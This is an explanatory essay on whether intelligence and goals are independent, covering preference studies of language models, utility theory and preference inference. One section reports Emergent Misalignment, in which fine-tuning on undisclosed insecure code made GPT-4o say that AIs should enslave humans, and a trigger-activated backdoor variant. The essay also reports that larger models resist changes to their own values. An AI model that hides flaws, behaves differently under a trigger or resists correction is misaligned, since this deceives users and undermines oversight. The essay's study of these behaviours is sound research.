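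A small disadvantage in growth can matter a great deal over time. Suppose two equally large populations of AIs grow by 10% and 9% a year. After 100 years the faster-growing one is about two and a half times as large as the other, and after 1,000 years it is more than 9,000 times as large. But a paperclip maximiser could avoid most of this disadvantage by putting off making paperclips and using all its resources for growth while it still had rivals. The author accepts that it could behave this way for a while, but questions whether its motivation would last.

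An AI could also defeat all its rivals early, while it still had its original goal. The author calls this the real crux, and answers that keeping control forever would be very hard and would continue to require intelligence. That may be true, but an AI could keep getting more intelligent in order to make more paperclips.

Competition may not favour intelligence. One reader mentions ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings well. Where programs can copy themselves quickly and with few resources, vast numbers of simple ones might do better than a few highly intelligent ones.

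It is also unclear how much we can learn about training from natural selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps, and that what they learn is lost when they die. Differences in how many offspring they leave then change the next generation slightly. Pope concludes that evolution is a bad analogy for how AI training produces abilities. It may be just as bad an analogy for how training produces values, since developers adjust a model directly and keep the result.

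### Whether more capable models have the same preferences

Researchers can measure some of this in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

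The answers were not perfectly consistent, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies at random around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If x's average is one point higher and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

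The formula fitted the larger models' choices better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, with a probability below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models with one another by treating each model's list of utilities as an arrow and measuring how closely the arrows pointed in the same direction. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a standard test of capability, had more similar utilities, a pattern the researchers call utility convergence.

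If the trend continued, intelligence and values would be far from independent among the systems people build, but this would not show that intelligence produces the values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, because different companies use much of the same text. Better students remember the same textbook more accurately and so agree with one another more, but what they agree on depends on the textbook. Training most likely produced both the models' abilities and their shared preferences. Confirming this would require training equally capable models on texts with very different values.

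The preferences weren't obviously benevolent, either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. When the researchers asked about futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models showed a greater dislike for reversals of their strongest preferences. Bostrom would expect this of an agent with final goals, though the researchers say it does not mean that today's models actively resist such changes.

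### How stable the preferences are

These exchange rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The original wording leaves out what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. When a critic reran the test on GPT-4o and added that those people would die, the rate fell from about six American lives for one Japanese life to less than two. The study's first author replied that the researchers had deliberately asked the models to compare the states of the world implied by two pieces of news, so a question about who lives and who dies could well get different answers. But he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function.

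*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by varying what a model was doing when it made its choice: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or no task at all. It tested five models on 50 outcomes. The broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47.

They also asked the models to compare 15 countries on six questions, including which has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. For each question, they compared a model's answers across all ten pairs of five contexts, which made 60 comparisons per model. The differences were statistically significant in 15 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if greater capability gave models a single fixed set of values,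 one would expect the more capable model's answers to differ less often.

This weakens the evidence for convergence but does not remove it. Capable models may well agree about broad priorities, since these stay the same when the task changes. To show that the models agree about particular trade-offs, researchers would have to test them in more than one context.

Newer models also give consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and its fitted utilities predict an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. This shows that each model is consistent with itself, but it doesn't show that the models agree with one another.

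*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They shared some preferences, such as technical jobs over real estate and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. According to the paper, training objectives do not explain many of these preferences. That means developers didn't aim for them, but the models could still have picked them up from their data, so the result does not settle whether intelligence or training is responsible.

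### Agreement about oak trees

Models are also becoming more alike in choices that have little to do with values. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the passages that models picked out in 120 web documents with those that human readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On their scale, agreement was 0.040 among the readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as the readers did.

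*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick one answer where many would do equally well. On one question, 95% of all the answers were "oak". Similar training data and methods are a much more natural explanation for this than intelligence, and they may also account for much of the agreement about values.

The census suggests that pre-training only partly explains why models agree. The models that agreed most were major companies' assistants with extensive post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a product. Models with only light post-training were among those that differed most. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, but Claude's fifth generation reversed the trend, so improving models does not automatically make them more alike.

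### Changing the training

Training one capable model towards different values is a more informative test than comparing existing models. Mazeika and colleagues did this on a small scale. They simulated a citizens' assembly using US census data, collected its members' preferences, and trained a model to share them. The model became less politically biased, even in situations that the training had not covered, so its capability had not fixed its political preferences.

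*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a more alarming change. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

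The researchers also trained GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. In another version, the assistant's code contained the same flaws, but the user had asked for them for a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. All of these models began as GPT-4o, so the training examples, not the model's initial intelligence, caused the differences in their conduct. The experiment is strong evidence that training can lead the same capable system towards very different conduct.

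The retrained GPT-4o is weaker evidence about final goals. Most of its answers were not misaligned, which one would not expect from a single-minded agent. The researchers also did not make the model more capable afterwards to see whether its bad conduct would last. Someone who thinks intelligence eventually corrects bad values could say GPT-4o was not intelligent enough to correct its own.

The experiment also shows that values can be hard to change one at a time. The researchers trained the model only to write flawed code, but it also became hostile in conversation. If this happens often, developers will find some combinations of traits much harder to produce than others. However, the version with the security class could write the same flawed code without the hostility, so the two did not have to go together.

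In a further version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the user's message included a particular trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. The trigger was a few characters long, and it changed how the model behaved towards people without changing its intelligence.

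## Whether a framework that fits every behaviour is empty

The experiments on language models all describe a system's choices as the result of preferences it acquired in training. A sceptic can object that if any behaviour counts as the pursuit of some goal, then describing a system by its goals gives no information, and neither does the orthogonality thesis.

One can find a goal to fit any behaviour, as the sceptic says, but goals may still explain something. Once someone specifies a goal in detail, it can rule out many behaviours.

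### A utility function for anything

Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function comes with a recipe. Take anything that acts, and write down what it would do after every possible history, meaning the whole sequence of things it has observed and done so far. Computer scientists call this complete list a policy. Then define the utility of taking action a after history h as

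U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that acts differently scores less, so by this standard the agent could not do better.

A robot arm whose motors are wired to a random number generator might jerk left, right and right again. The recipe produces a utility function that scores this sequence 3 and the other seven possible sequences of three jerks 2, 1 or 0. If the arm had jerked left all three times, the recipe would have produced a different utility function, with three lefts scoring highest.

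(The recipe needs a small correction when an agent's actions affect how long it lasts. If the arm would burn out after three jerks but could last for ten steps by holding still once, it would score 9 by holding still and only 3 by acting as it does. To prevent this, the function has to give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy.)

Shah was responding to people who argued that a very intelligent AI must maximise expected utility, since otherwise others could exploit its inconsistencies, and that it would therefore pursue goals as single-mindedly as a paperclip maximiser. Shah replied that the jerking arm also maximises a utility function, and it isn't pursuing anything. Concluding that an AI will have goals requires a further premise, for example about what people will choose to build. Shah did not intend this point as an objection to the orthogonality thesis.

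The recipe is also useless for prediction. Nobody can write down the arm's utility function without first finding out what the arm does.

### What the framework needs as input

Decision theory derives a behaviour from an agent's preferences, beliefs and options. It can fit any behaviour if we are free to choose those inputs, but if they are given, it usually yields just one. Any other behaviour would then count against that description of the agent.

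The walker gave a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to staying dry with free hands. When the chance of rain is 60%, she maximises expected utility by taking the umbrella. If she leaves it at home, either one of the inputs was wrong or she did not maximise expected utility.

It may be hard to tell which input was wrong. If she thought the chance of rain was only 40%, leaving the umbrella would come to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so she would leave it at home even with the same preferences. Someone who only sees her set off without it cannot tell whether she minds the rain less or expects less of it, so they have to find out her beliefs as well as her preferences.

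Physicists accept Newton's second law, F = ma, although it too predicts nothing until someone specifies a force. A 2-kilogram block accelerates at 5 metres per second squared if the force on it is 10 newtons, and at 10 if the force is 20. Any motion fits the law for some force. If the block traced out your name on the table, you could multiply its mass by its acceleration at each moment and call the result the force. Mechanics isn't empty, though, because we can find the forces in other ways. The pull of gravity depends on masses and distances, and the pull of a spring depends on how far it is stretched.

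The evidence for a preference must likewise come from something other than the behaviour the preference is supposed to explain. If the only evidence that a man likes gambling is that he is gambling tonight, his liking for it does not explain why he is doing so. It might help predict what he will do next week, but only if his tastes last that long, which is a further assumption.

We can sometimes infer an input from behaviour, provided that the input has other consequences. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred an extra force and attributed it to an unseen planet. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that spot. They tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, but never found a planet that would account for it.

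No general law specifies an agent's preferences the way the law of gravitation specifies the pull between two planets, so people have to establish preferences case by case. This makes the framework easier to abuse than Newton's law, because someone can adjust the preferences to fit the result, but a critic can point out that they have done so.

### Counting the choices that a ranking excludes

If the list of outcomes stays fixed, the framework can exclude a lot even before anyone knows the preferences. Suppose an agent has to choose between each pair from an apple, a banana and a cherry, and always strictly prefers one of the two. There are three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. If the agent ranks the fruits and always picks the higher one, only six of these patterns are possible, because there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank three fruits. The other two patterns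 are circular. In one, the agent picks the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. In the other, every choice is reversed.

The share of patterns that fit a ranking falls quickly as the list grows.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
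| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | About 12% |
| 10 | 45 | About 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | About 1 in 10 million |

(For n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The number of patterns is 2 to that power, and the number of rankings is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.)

An agent that picked at random from each pair of ten fruits would almost certainly not fit any ranking, so the claim that an agent has one is risky. A specific ranking allows only one pattern of choices. Even part of a ranking can be enough to make predictions. If an agent with a ranking picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, those four choices determine what it will pick from the other six pairs of those five fruits.

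The requirement that preferences are strict matters. An agent indifferent among all five fruits could pick either fruit from any pair, so if observers allow for ties and cannot detect them, all 1,024 patterns fit.

Choices involving chance add further restrictions. Suppose an agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate ice cream to the certainty of vanilla. If it maximises expected utility, it must also prefer a 35% chance of chocolate to a 50% chance of vanilla, because halving both chances halves both expected utilities (counting no ice cream as 0). This is true whatever utilities it gives to the two flavours. An agent that chose the chocolate gamble in one case and refused it in the other would not be maximising the expected utility of ice cream.

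### When outcomes include the whole history

All these restrictions depend on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose the agent picks an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday, and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. If the outcomes are just the three fruits, these choices form a circle. But if the outcomes also include the day, eating an apple on Monday is different from eating one on Wednesday. Each fruit is offered on two days, so there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. A ranking that puts Monday's apple, Tuesday's banana and Wednesday's cherry above the other three fits all the agent's choices.

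We can find a ranking to fit any other set of choices in the same way, so all eight patterns are now acceptable. With five fruits and ten days, there are 20 outcomes, and all 1,024 patterns are acceptable.

The earlier choices also no longer help an observer predict the later ones, unless she has some reason to think that the agent regards one day's apple much like another's. There are 720 ways to rank six outcomes, and each of the eight patterns fits exactly 90 of them, so whatever the agent ate on Monday and Tuesday, equally many rankings fit either choice on Wednesday. Shah's recipe takes this to the extreme by allowing every history to count as a separate outcome.

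Many ordinary goals concern the past, so it would not help to define an outcome as a snapshot of the world that leaves out how things got that way. A marathon runner wants to reach the finish line by running there, although a taxi would put her in the same place. A snapshot is too narrow to capture her goal, but if outcomes include complete histories, the framework fits any behaviour. Anyone who uses the framework therefore has to decide, before looking at the choices in question, which parts of the past the agent cares about.

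In an online discussion of Shah's argument, one commenter thought that the appeal to histories missed the point. An agent with circular preferences would pay a penny to swap its apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple. It would then have an apple again and be three cents poorer. In theory, it might enjoy trading in circles. The commenter argued that training which rewards later results would eliminate any such taste, as evolution does in animals.

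Another participant accepted this argument but pointed out that it supplies the premise Shah had said was missing. A fact about how people train AI systems, rather than the mathematics of utility, excludes the circular agent. The same fact gives an observer a reason, independent of the agent's choices, to treat Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple as the same outcome.

### The dispute in economics

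Economists have argued since at least the 1930s about whether utility is an empty idea. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) distinguishes the claim that people maximise explicit payoffs, such as money, from the claim that they maximise utility.

In his view, experiments have refuted the claim about payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair, and how they play varies across cultures.

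Hodgson argues that no experiment could refute the claim that people maximise their utility, because nobody can observe utility. Some people would rather take $10 for certain than a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average. An economist can say that they dislike risk and are still maximising their utility. If a diner prefers steak one day and fish the next, the economist can say that the diner may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. If a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the economist can say that the two Zs were slightly different, since no two situations are exactly alike. The preferences then involve two separate options, Z1 and Z2, and no longer form a circle.

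Hodgson objects that the theory explains very little in any particular case because it can fit anything. For example, the economist Gary Becker claimed to derive testable predictions about human behaviour from the theory, but Hodgson says they all depended on assumptions Becker had added. Hodgson does not call the theory a tautology, since it might be false that people maximise anything.

This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because predictions from Newton's second law also depend on added assumptions about the forces. To show that Becker's predictions were empty, a critic would have to show that his added assumptions were untestable too, or that he chose them after seeing the results.

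Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, propose a precise way to find out how much of a theory is testable. They weaken the theory just enough to remove every claim that no finite set of data could refute, and treat the rest as its empirical content. If the data are choices between pairs, the empirical content of utility maximisation includes transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. It excludes the claim that these preferences come from a utility function, because no data could distinguish a person who has one from a person who merely has a consistent ranking. On this analysis, Hodgson is right that utility itself cannot be tested, but choices that violate transitivity could still refute the theory.

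Whether a claim is testable depends on what observers can record. Suppose they can record only that someone finds one thing at least as good as another. They could then never refute the claim that she can compare any two things, because failing to observe a preference doesn't show that none exists.

Shopping is a more informative test than choices between pairs, because prices show what else the shopper could have afforded. For example, a woman might spend $10 a week on apples and bread.

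| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left. If she always prefers having a little more to having a little less, her week 1 purchase shows that she prefers the basket with more bread, and her week 2 purchase shows that she prefers the one with more apples. No single utility function that always increases with quantity fits both weeks.

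The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits all of a shopper's purchases unless they contain a circle like this one, which can run through many weeks. If a function fits, one can always choose one that rises with every extra item and is concave, which roughly means that each further loaf adds less than the one before. As Chambers and colleagues note, assuming that utility has this shape therefore adds nothing testable. Afriat's theorem partly supports both sides, because a shopper's purchases could refute utility maximisation but not some of the assumptions economists often add to it.

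Hodgson could reply that a loaf in week 2 is not the same good as a loaf in week 1, because her circumstances will have changed in some way. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik address this problem in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (1999) and take a position between the two sides.

They first reject a popular argument by another economist, Lawrence Boland. He held that nobody could refute the claim that everyone maximises something, because there is no end to the things a person might maximise. They compare this claim to the claim that every child breathes in some air pollutant that makes anyone exposed to it in their first year completely bald by 25. A single thirty-year-old with hair refutes that claim, however many pollutants there may be. Similarly, a person's choices could refute the claim that they maximise something if an observer knew what their options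 were.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which options a person is choosing between. Suppose a party guest takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when it holds one apple and several oranges. His choices are inconsistent if his options are just "apple", "orange" and "pear". But if he thinks it rude to take the last apple, then taking it is a different option from taking one of several, and his choices are consistent. An observer who sees an apparent inconsistency can't be sure whether the guest lacks a stable ranking or she has described his options wrongly.

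Other people's reactions can cause the same confusion. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game in which a player should choose move a when a, b and c are available, but should choose c if b is removed. Removing b changes what her opponent will do, and so changes the results of a and c, but her preferences about those results stay the same.

They conclude that nobody can refute maximisation by itself without controlling every feature of the situation, which is hardly possible. But they add that any hypothesis faces a version of this difficulty. A surprising temperature reading could mean that a theory of heat is wrong or that the thermometer is broken. If this difficulty made utility maximisation vacuous, it would make most of science vacuous too.

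A new description of the options can also make predictions that we can test. If the guest leaves the last apple because taking it would look rude, he should be willing to take it when he is alone in the kitchen. If he still takes an orange, manners do not explain his choice. An economist could then say that he has a special dislike of last apples in kitchens, but someone who keeps making exceptions like this is again fitting the preferences to the behaviour.

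### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle, from neuroscience, has a much wider scope than utility theory. According to the principle, organisms keep themselves in the states they expect to be in by minimising free energy, which roughly measures how improbable their sensations are, given their model of what causes them. An observation with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, which is about 0.7 for an even chance and 4.6 for one chance in a hundred, and free energy is an upper limit on surprise. A fish would find the sensation of lying on a beach very improbable, so a fish that keeps its free energy low will stay in the water. Some recent versions of the principle apply to every physical thing that persists over time.

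One AI safety researcher calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and adds that some of its supporters agree. The researcher argues that it follows from little more than the fact that a thing maintains itself, so it is as true of bacteria as of human brains and is a poor starting point for understanding what is special about brains. The researcher suggests testing any claim about what the principle implies for organisms by considering a very simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment, where there is nothing to learn. The principle would apply to that organism too, so it can't imply that organisms learn about their surroundings.

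The same critic accepts that being a tautology is not a fault in itself, since every theorem in mathematics is one in this sense. Physicists rely on Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, because it saves them from repeating much the same reasoning for each new problem. The critic does not think the free energy principle saves any such work. Suppose an engineer connects a heater to two thermostats so that it comes on only when both call for heat. The heater's behaviour is easy to work out if one treats the setup as a feedback system, and much harder if one starts from the idea that the thermostats "predict" a constant temperature.

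The philosopher Hohwy, in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, acknowledges that the free energy principle may seem "too ambitious or too trivial" to take seriously. He compares it with the theory of evolution, which also tries to explain everything in its field with a few basic ideas. It would be strange to claim that evolution explains 70% of life and something else explains the rest. He therefore thinks the principle's wide scope is no reason to reject it, and that it has to be judged on the evidence. Elsewhere he defends the principle as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. On that account, support for it should come from conceptual and mathematical arguments, and it should be used as a standard for more specific theories about how brains work.

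These two defences are hard to combine. If evidence has to decide whether the principle is true, then some observation could count against it, but no observation could count against an analysis of a concept. The second defence seems better to me, but it concedes most of what the critic says, because everything testable would then come from the more specific theories.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that when he says a brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences, he means that describing its behaviour and describing it as making inferences are mathematically equivalent, and that people can interpret this equivalence in several ways. He points out that an astronomer can describe the moon's movement exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, but someone who wants to land there also has to know where the craters are. Similarly, describing a woman's brain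 as making inferences doesn't tell us what she wants for lunch.

### Why active inference needs preferences

Active inference is a theory of decision-making based on the free energy principle, and it needs to represent what an agent wants. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that it normally does this with a probability distribution over goal states or observations, called the agent's prior preferences, whereas other methods use rewards. If an agent gives a high probability to a room temperature of 20°C, it will turn on the heating when the room is cold. If it gives a high probability to 5°C, it will open a window. The equations are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict whether the agent will open the window until someone specifies its preferences.

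It may seem odd to represent a preference as a probability. A patient can expect an injection to hurt without wanting it to, and the critic of the free energy principle complains that active inference blurs this difference. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, keep the two apart. They use a forecast F for what the agent expects to happen if it takes action a, and a target T for what it wants to happen. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which they define in one version as

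G(a) = D_KL[F(o | a) ‖ T(o | a)] + E[H(F(o | s))]

Here o stands for what the agent will observe and s for the state of the world. D_KL measures how far the forecast is from the target, and is zero when they match. The other term is the average uncertainty about the observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world. The agent therefore favours actions it expects to bring about what it wants and lead to states where its observations are predictable.

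Champion and colleagues show that in this version, the way an agent senses the world can restrict what it is able to want. Their example has two states and two observations, which one can picture as two rooms and a lamp that is either green or red. The lamp is green 60% of the time in one room and 40% of the time in the other. If the agent's target is to be in the greener room with probability p, then its target for seeing green has to be

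0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

The probability of seeing green can't be lower than 0.4 or higher than 0.6. If a programmer wants the agent to aim at seeing green with probability 0.8, solving the equation gives p = 2. No probability can be greater than 1, so the agent can't have this target.

The framework therefore excludes some preferences before anyone has observed what the agent does. But this restriction is narrow. It arises when a design combines targets for observations with targets for states. According to the paper, preferences about states are always valid, and working programs can use either kind of target. The restriction also disappears if each state always produces its own distinctive observation.

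This limit does not threaten the orthogonality thesis, because there is no sign that it gets tighter as intelligence rises. If the lamp were green 90% of the time in one room and 10% in the other, the agent could have any target from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.8. A more capable agent would usually find it easier to get sharper senses, though they are not the same thing as intelligence.

### What the thesis needs from the framework

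If "having a goal" meant only "fitting some utility function", the vacuity objection would succeed. By Shah's recipe, the dim sand counter that loses its place whenever the tide comes in is perfectly maximising a utility function that assigns a 1 to losing its place. A rock would maximise its own utility function just as perfectly. Since nothing could be better or worse at achieving its goals, Bostrom's graph would lose its intelligence axis as well as its goal axis.

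The thesis therefore needs a stricter sense of "goal", one that lets us say the sand counter was trying to count and did it badly. In that sense the thesis is not vacuous, because people can and do disagree with it. Anyone who thinks that moral facts would compel every sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them has to deny that a brilliant agent could be willing to sacrifice people in order to count sand.

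A theory can also matter without making firm predictions. Chris_Leong (2020), in *Theories That Can Explain Everything*, gives the example of evolutionary psychology, whose hypotheses are often too flexible to refute easily even though evolution must have shaped human behaviour somehow. If all the viable theories on a subject imply A, and someone proposes another viable theory that is compatible with either A or B, people have to take B seriously again. The orthogonality thesis makes people take seriously the possibility of a superintelligence that does not care about them. Chris_Leong also suspects that people who complain that a theory predicts too little sometimes object instead to what it would lead them to expect.

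The vacuity objection does undermine one argument for the thesis. Decision theory allows any utilities to be combined with any beliefs, but this doesn't show that goals and intelligence are independent in real minds. Similarly, a hospital form with separate boxes for age and occupation allows someone to enter "3" and "surgeon", but that doesn't show that a three-year-old could be a surgeon.

The argument gets weaker the more kinds of agent the framework fits. Millidge's delivery robot, which has memorised its turns, has no separate reward function for an engineer to replace, yet a utility function fits its behaviour as well as it fits a planner's. A utility function would also fit the behaviour of an agent whose values grew out of its intelligence and could not exist without it. We therefore can't infer from the fit that any of these agents has a goal separable from the rest of its mind.

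The separate slots give some support to the logical version of the thesis, because we can describe a brilliant sand counter without breaking any rule of decision theory. An opponent can answer that decision theory leaves out some necessary connection between intelligence and values, just as the form leaves out how long it takes to train a surgeon. The opponent would then have to say what the connection is. The slots don't support the physical version or the strong form, which depend on how minds work and how people can build them.

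## How to tell whether an attributed goal predicts anything

No general law specifies what an agent wants, so people usually infer its preferences from its behaviour and then use them to explain more of its behaviour. This works only if the observed behaviour is evidence for some preferences over others.

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is a useless answer that always fits, because it makes all actions equally good. In 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which gives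 no margin.

### Three ways to choose tea

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the agent's actions, which depend on both.

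Suppose a woman goes to the same café every day, where she can have tea or coffee, and always has tea. At least three descriptions fit her.

| Description | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | She takes the drink she values more. |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | She takes the drink she values less. |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | She says "tea" whatever she values. |

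If she is perverse, she would rather have coffee but always fails to get it. Her values and her way of choosing are both the opposite of the competent woman's, so she makes the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three kinds of description are available for any behaviour, however complicated. In fact, any reward function will fit the behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner.

The difference matters to a friend who wants to buy her a drink. He should bring tea if she is competent and coffee if she is perverse, and if she has a habit, the choice makes no difference. If each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her, bringing tea might leave her 2 points worse off than bringing coffee. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1, and he could not guarantee a smaller one. This is a simple case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier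 work: whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

It also matters for the orthogonality thesis, where we imagine changing an agent's intelligence while keeping its goal fixed. Both descriptions fit everything the woman does now, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if she were more intelligent. If she became better at getting what she values, she would keep ordering tea under the competent description and switch to coffee under the perverse one.

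Watching the woman for longer may not reveal her values. An observer can wait until the café offers cocoa and see whether she chooses it over tea. But a perverse woman with the opposite values will take cocoa whenever a competent woman would, so the observer still can't tell which of the two she is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The perverse description is about as simple as the competent one by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. By this measure, the rule gives little reason to reject the perverse description, even though most people would find it far-fetched.

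A description of someone as acting from habit is also nearly as short as any account of their values and planning can be. Any such account has to be detailed enough to generate their behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. If that program takes 1,000 lines, no account can take many fewer. A programmer can describe the person as having a habit in 1,001 lines, by taking the same program and adding a line that sets every value to zero.

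The account that most people would accept is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to separate how much someone likes chocolate from the number's effect on them, and do the same for every other bias. People from different cultures separate preferences from biases differently, and one person may do so differently depending on how the question is worded. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the account contains information that is not in the behaviour. They also admit that length depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right account was a single character.

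Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour is hopeless. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

The perverse agent is less of a problem for some machines than for people. A navigation program might give each route a number and choose the lowest. Its engineers would say that the numbers are costs, though one could also say that the program values long journeys and perversely chooses short ones. A better version would find even shorter routes, which is a good reason to side with the engineers. The woman is harder to judge because she might be miserable whenever her tea arrives.

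### Goals that save work

Attributing a goal to a system may make the system easier to predict, even if its behaviour does not single out one goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to Shah, calls a system goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as maximising something.

"Efficient" can refer to effort. Someone playing against a chess program could predict its next move by working through its code by hand, but it would usually be easier to ask what they would do in its place if they wanted to win. "Efficient" can also refer to the length of the prediction. For the robot arm that jerks left or right at random, a list of 1,000 jerks takes 1,000 bits. The utility function from Shah's recipe has to contain the same list, and the predictor also needs instructions for maximising that function, so attributing a goal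 to the arm makes the prediction longer but no more accurate.

This test deals well with Shah's recipe, but it cannot separate the competent woman from the perverse one, because their descriptions are equally long. It also depends on who is predicting. Shah answered that many people without technical knowledge, including some of his relatives, have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as wanting things, and that they still need not worry that it will take over the world. Program length is less subjective. According to the *Comment*, people who use different programming languages will disagree about length by at most a fixed amount, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this amount can be arbitrarily large.

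Another reader doubted that the test would help in practice. To find out whether an AI is best predicted as a maximiser, researchers would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with how various maximisers would behave. If they could do that, they could probably directly answer the question they care about, such as whether the AI would deceive them.

### New choices and changed circumstances

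A more practical test is to fit a goal to some of an agent's choices and use it to predict the others. Researchers have already used this test on language models. Shah's recipe fails it because the recipe predicts nothing in advance. But all three descriptions of the woman pass, since each predicts that she will have tea tomorrow.

Changed circumstances can expose a habit. Psychologists sometimes make a reward less valuable and check whether an animal goes on working for it. If the café started salting its tea, a woman who ordered it out of habit would carry on, at least for a while, but one who liked the taste would stop. (A sceptic could say that her habit was always to order tea unless it is salty. That habit gets longer with every new test, though, while "she likes the taste of tea" stays the same.)

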